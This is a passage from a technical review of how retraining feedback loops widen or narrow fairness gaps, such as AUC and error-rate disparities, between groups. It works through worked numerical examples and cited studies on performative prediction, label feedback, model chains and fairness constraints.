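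Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin makes this easy to see. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of a positive outcome is ½ + θx. The actual chance is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the real link between the feature and the outcome, and ε is the effect of the prediction itself. Retraining gives

next θ = μ + ε × present θ

This has the same form as the formula for the gap, and θ settles at μ/(1 − ε).

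Suppose developers fit θ separately for two groups, and half the people in each group have each value of x. Both groups have a μ of 0.2, but staff act on the predictions only in group A, so ε is 0.2 in group A and 0 in group B. If pairs of people with the same score count as half correct, the AUC on recorded labels is ½ + μ + εθ.

| Model in use | Recorded AUC, group A | Recorded AUC, group B | AUC gap |
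|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| First | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.040 |
| Second | 0.748 | 0.700 | 0.048 |
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.050 |

The first row shows the AUCs that the first model would have if nobody acted on it. Both groups' models converge quickly, and the AUC gap between them grows from 0 to 0.05, following the recurrence with ρ = 0.2 and c = 0.04. On true labels the gap would stay at zero, because every model ranks people with x = 1 above people with x = −1. An auditor could discover this only with labels that the model had not influenced.

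*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which accuracy diverges between two groups instead. In both groups, a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people who start at 0.5 or above are positives. People can raise their feature to improve their chances of being accepted, but this doesn't change whether they are positives. Group a can raise it by 0.2 times the model's threshold, and group b by only 0.01 times the threshold. Group a makes up 70% of people, so retraining pushes the threshold up from 0.5 until it settles at 0.625. Accuracy is then 100% in group a and 88% in group b, because the model rejects positives in group b who could not raise their feature enough.

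The AUC gap in this example is zero throughout. Everyone in a group moves by the same amount, so the positives in each group always rank above the negatives. The stable model harms group b because both groups share a threshold, and separate thresholds would fix this.

In another example from Jin and colleagues, people leave when the model performs badly for them. The smaller group starts with 30% of users, but in the only stable outcome all of its members have left, so the AUC gap is undefined.

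### Testing whether disparities will grow

*Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026), a review of formal approaches to bias, describes a test that can handle several interacting quantities. If s is the state of the system at one round, the state at the next round is h(s), where h includes both the model's decisions and the world's response to them. The Jacobian of h is a table of how much each quantity at the next round changes when each quantity at this round changes slightly. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain combinations of the quantities. Small disturbances all fade over repeated rounds if the spectral radius is below 1, and some of them grow if it is above 1.

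If the AUC gap is the only quantity, the spectral radius is the absolute value of ρ. The test is more useful with two quantities. Suppose the AUC gap and the shortfall in group B's share of the data would each shrink to 80% of its size per round on its own, but each also adds 30% of its size to the other, measured on suitable scales. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both grow by about 10% per round, although a developer who studied either one alone would expect it to shrink.

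The review applies the test to predictive policing, using a rule that moves each area's predicted share of crime towards its share of recorded crime. If two areas have the same crime rate but recorded crime follows patrols, the rule leaves the predicted shares unchanged, so the factor is exactly 1 and any initial imbalance persists.

Like the convergence theorem, the test ignores c, so a system can pass it and still settle at a large gap. The test also describes only small disturbances around a given state, and developers would have to estimate how every quantity responds to every other to use it. The review's chart of bias growing under feedback is conceptual and not based on measurements.

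Ahmad and colleagues also define an amplification factor for a model f, which is different from the amplification ratio of an AUC gap:

α = the highest possible value of D(f(P) ‖ f(P′)) / D(P ‖ P′)

P and P′ are two sets of inputs, such as the records of two groups, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For a fixed model that applies the same rule to both sets, α can never exceed 1, because the data-processing inequality proves that passing two distributions through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart. α therefore cannot reveal amplification by a single model, although according to the review a value above 1 is a sign that the model magnifies differences in the data. It also does not measure whether the members of either group are ranked in the right order.

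### Fresh labels from people

Developers can limit c and ρ by adding labels that no model produced. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) derives how many of these labels developers need when people use a model to label new data, such as photographs they post online. Each round adds m examples labeled by humans and k examples labeled by the current model, and developers then retrain on everything collected so far.

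The result depends on a property that Taori and Hashimoto call uniform faithfulness. They measure bias with a score for each example and its label, averaged over all examples. The score might be 1 whenever an image of a woman has the label "nurse", for instance. A training method is uniformly faithful with error δ if the average for the trained model's labels is always within δ of the average in its training data. The model's average can then never drift further from the average in human labels than

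(m + k)/m × δ

If δ is 0.01 and each round has 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels, the limit is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Doubling the human labels to 2,000 would lower it to 0.03. Without human labels, there is no limit.

The recurrence gives the same answer. If each model trained only on the latest batch, in which the previous model labelled 4,000 of the 5,000 examples, 80% of the previous model's bias would carry over (ρ = 0.8) and training would add at most 0.01 (c = 0.01). The bias would then settle at 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 at most. Keeping older data slows the approach to this limit but doesn't change it.

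The bound applies on average over many runs, and it assumes that δ does not rise as the dataset grows. It also assumes that the model influences only the labels and not the mix of examples, so nobody leaves or goes untested. The bound limits only the bias that the loop adds, not bias already in the human labels.

How the model chooses its labels strongly affects δ. Taori and Hashimoto describe a set of images of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the images to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the likelier label labels every new image "nurse". Once these new images have doubled the size of the dataset, the share of nurses has risen from 67% to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities would keep the share at 67%, but would get more individual labels wrong.

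Three experiments supported this explanation:

- In image classification with a skewed mix of labels, the loop stayed stable and within the bound. Retraining improved accuracy but increased bias.
- In a task that involved labelling the roles of people in pictures, δ was large from the start, and gender bias rose rapidly.
- In text generation, toxicity and repetition both increased. They increased much less when the model sampled its words than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Overfitting the model to its training data made beam search considerably more stable, because such models tend to reproduce the mix of their training data.

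The bound does not apply directly to AUC, because it covers averages of scores that each depend on a single example, whereas AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative. For example, the positives in group B's list of ten patients are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. If a loop changed the label at rank 2 to positive and the label at rank 6 to negative, the share of positives would still be 30%, so a bias measure based on that share would not change. But the recorded AUC would rise from 0.81 to 1.00, and the gap with group A would go from 0.14 to −0.05.

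False positive labels are a bigger problem when the outcome is rare. If 5% of a group's patients are true positives and the retraining loop wrongly labels another 1% as positive, the average label rises by only 0.01, but one in six recorded positives is false.

Only the human labels can correct a wrong ranking. If the old model wrongly ranks patients with fever above patients with low blood pressure, the labels sampled from it will on average follow the same order, and the next model will learn that order again.

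### Loops that correct themselves

Some feedback loops supply the information that a model lacks. Pagan and colleagues simulated several kinds of loop in a recommender system for 1,000 users in two groups. A logistic regression predicted each user's interest in an item from the share of earlier recommendations the user had clicked on, and the system recommended the item if the prediction was above 0.5.

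In one simulation, the system initially underestimated the interest of users in group 2 by 0.2 on average, and its measurements for both groups contained random error. Each new recommendation gave it accurate evidence of what a user liked. After 50,000 steps, the underestimate had almost disappeared and the random error had shrunk.

Reducing the random error would change the AUC within group 2, because random errors put people in the wrong order, but correcting the underestimate would not. A loop like this could therefore narrow the AUC gap if one group's measurements start out noisier.

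The earlier formula for normally distributed scores shows how much the gap shrinks when measurements are averaged. Suppose the mean scores of the positives and negatives are 1.5 apart in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital measures group A precisely, but each measurement in group B has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging n measurements divides the error's variance by n.

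| Measurements per person in group B | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.856 | 0.829 | 0.027 |
| 16 | 0.856 | 0.848 | 0.007 |

The gap shrinks only if people in group B keep getting measured. If the model sent tests mainly to group A, retraining would add little new data on group B, and the gap would not shrink.

Pagan and colleagues also simulated selective labels. The first model predicted 0.5 for everyone, and the system then learned about users' interest only when it recommended the item. Group 1 was more interested on average, so it got more recommendations, and its prediction error soon approached zero. Predictions for group 2 stayed poor for much longer. They eventually became accurate only because random variation in the click histories pushed a few of its members above the recommendation threshold, which had the same effect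 as deliberate exploration in lending.

The disparity in prediction error widened early in this simulation and later closed, so the reported result would depend on when the simulation stopped. This disparity is separate from the AUC gap, which depends on how the model ranks people. The model used only click history, so once it learned that more clicks meant more interest, it ranked everyone by click history, and further retraining could not change that order.

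Other feedback loops in the same study made things worse. When users left after getting no recommendation and newcomers tended to resemble the remaining users, group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89. When recommendations changed what people were interested in, the groups' interests moved further apart. When recommendations changed how often people clicked, predictions drifted about 0.2 from users' real interest and stayed there.

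### Chains of models

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tested a more extreme loop, in which each classifier learned only from labels assigned by its predecessor. On images of digits, coloured to create two artificial groups, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. Differences between the groups grew, both in the share of images labelled positive and in error rates. Each difference rose by about 0.2 on the harder of the two digit datasets. On FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 57% to chance within ten generations.

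The researchers then tried resampling, drawing 25–33% more images than each training batch needed and selecting from them to make every combination of group and label as close to equally common as possible. This reduced the differences in error rates and in positive labels on the digits and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. On the easier digits, however, the difference in error rates began to rise again after about 15 generations, while the difference in positive labels kept falling. Resampling did not help on FairFace, because the image generator produced too few faces of six of the seven racial groups to select from.

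Keeping real images in the training data was a simpler remedy. When they made up half of the data, performance declined much less, and resampling then provided less additional benefit.

None of this was visible when each classifier was tested against its predecessor's labels. In those tests, each classifier had almost 100% accuracy and the same error rates for the groups, for the same reason that recorded AUC can rise after deployment.

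Resampling might do little to shrink the AUC gap when the labels come from the old model, though Wyllie and colleagues did not measure AUC. In the two-feature example, giving group B as much weight as group A would close the gap if the labels were true. But the old model labels both groups using the same shared direction, so a new model trained on those labels would learn that direction again, however much weight group B received.

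In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that repeatedly training models on generated images need not increase bias. In each generation, they trained an image generator on the current dataset, added its images to the original ones and trained several classifiers on the result. They kept at most three generations' worth of generated images and filtered out the worst. The groups were colours or subclasses of images rather than demographic groups.

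| Dataset | Accuracy over the generations | Bias over the generations |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Rose for most classifiers | Slightly lower on measures that average over groups, but some classifiers got worse on their weakest groups |
| Everyday objects, trained from scratch | Fell, by up to 20% for the smallest classifier | Differences in true positive rates narrowed for all classifiers |
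| Everyday objects, pretrained classifiers | Fell faster | Worse for more of the classifiers |
| Objects that usually appear against a typical background | Fell for larger classifiers, but rose at first for smaller ones | Classifiers relied less on the background |

In the second row, the differences narrowed while accuracy fell, which is a reason for caution. As in the earlier table of AUC measures, two groups can become more equal because a model gets worse for both.

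To explain the mixed results, the researchers conjecture that each generation multiplies the bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the classifier's capacity, and the quality and balance of the generated images. Bias grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. They did not estimate this factor from their data. Their conjecture is the recurrence without c, so it implies that a model that starts unbiased will stay unbiased. Pokharel and colleagues' chance disparities suggest that this is too optimistic.

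### Fairness constraints at every round

Developers might try to keep the gap small by imposing a fairness constraint each time they retrain. The retention study by Zhang, Khalili and colleagues showed that such a constraint can drive a group away. The constraint can also stop a group from catching up.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) models a decision maker, such as a college, that retrains every year on old records, a few new records labelled by humans, and many new records labelled by the previous model. Applicants know the previous year's model and actually improve their qualifications if doing so would get them in and takes little enough effort. The disadvantaged group is the one that would have the lower acceptance rate if the college used the most accurate threshold for each group.

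Xie and Zhang prove that without a constraint, the disadvantaged group can overtake the other in the next round for some distributions of features and costs. If the college equalises acceptance rates every year, and applicants know the threshold precisely enough, the disadvantaged group always remains disadvantaged in the next round. The constraint lowers the group's threshold, so its members have no reason to improve beyond the lower level. Suppose the most accurate threshold is 0.6 and the constraint lowers it to 0.5. Applicants who would have improved to 0.6 now stop at 0.5, and the college would reject them if it dropped the constraint.

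"Precisely enough" has an exact meaning here. The standard deviation of applicants' errors about the threshold must be below

(θ − θ′) × √(a − b)

where θ and θ′ are the group's thresholds without and with the constraint, a is the other group's initial acceptance rate, and b is the disadvantaged group's present rate without the constraint. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5 and rates of 0.50 and 0.34, the limit is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If applicants are less certain than that, the theorem does not apply, and the constraint may or may not hold the group back.

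Xie and Zhang also examined two groups that are identical except that human labels favour one of them. If human labels are scarce, the model accepts more applicants every year until it accepts everyone, which makes acceptance rates equal but the model useless. If the model samples its labels, as Taori and Hashimoto suggest, acceptance rates stay steady, and so does the difference between the groups. Sampling labels only for the favoured group narrows the difference until the other group overtakes it, after which the difference widens again. In one simulation, the difference was smallest after five rounds, so Xie and Zhang suggest stopping retraining at such a point. To do this for an AUC gap, developers would need estimates precise enough to recognise the minimum.

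Jin and colleagues show that penalising the difference between two groups' losses at every round, or using standard robust training, can also stop the models from converging, even though both methods work well on data that do not change in response to the model. They propose other penalties and weights, and prove that these can reduce unfairness while still letting the models converge. They measure differences in loss and in groups' shares of the population, not in AUC.

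### Conditions and the evidence for them

The table lists conditions that can narrow a disparity or keep it from growing, and the part of the loop each one acts on.

| Condition | What it acts on | Does the evidence concern AUC? |
|---|---|---|
| Each round adds less disparity than fades | The balance between ρ and c | Only in invented examples |
| The data respond weakly to the model (εβ/γ below 1) | How far the model moves each round | No. The theorem concerns parameters, and a stable model can leave a gap |
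| People keep supplying labels that no model influenced | The share of bias that carries over | No. The bound covers averages over single cases |
| Models sample labels instead of picking the likeliest | New bias in each round's labels | No. Experiments measured gender bias, toxicity and repetition |
| New data measure a badly measured group more accurately | Errors in features | No. The simulation measured errors in users' estimated interest |
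| Developers resample groups and labels, with a supply of real data | The mix of the training data | No. Experiments measured accuracy, positive labels and error rates |
| Clinicians reject some false alarms, or developers drop flagged patients | False labels | Yes, but only for all patients together |
| A lender accepts some applicants at random | Missing outcomes | Yes, but only for all applicants together |
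| A lender trains for the worst case among refused applicants | Missing outcomes | No. The experiment measured loss, distance from the stable model and acceptance |
| Developers train for the worst-served group | Members leaving | No. Experiments measured accuracy, satisfaction and retention |
| A better model makes more of thin credit files | Ranking within the group | Yes, between groups, but without a retraining loop |
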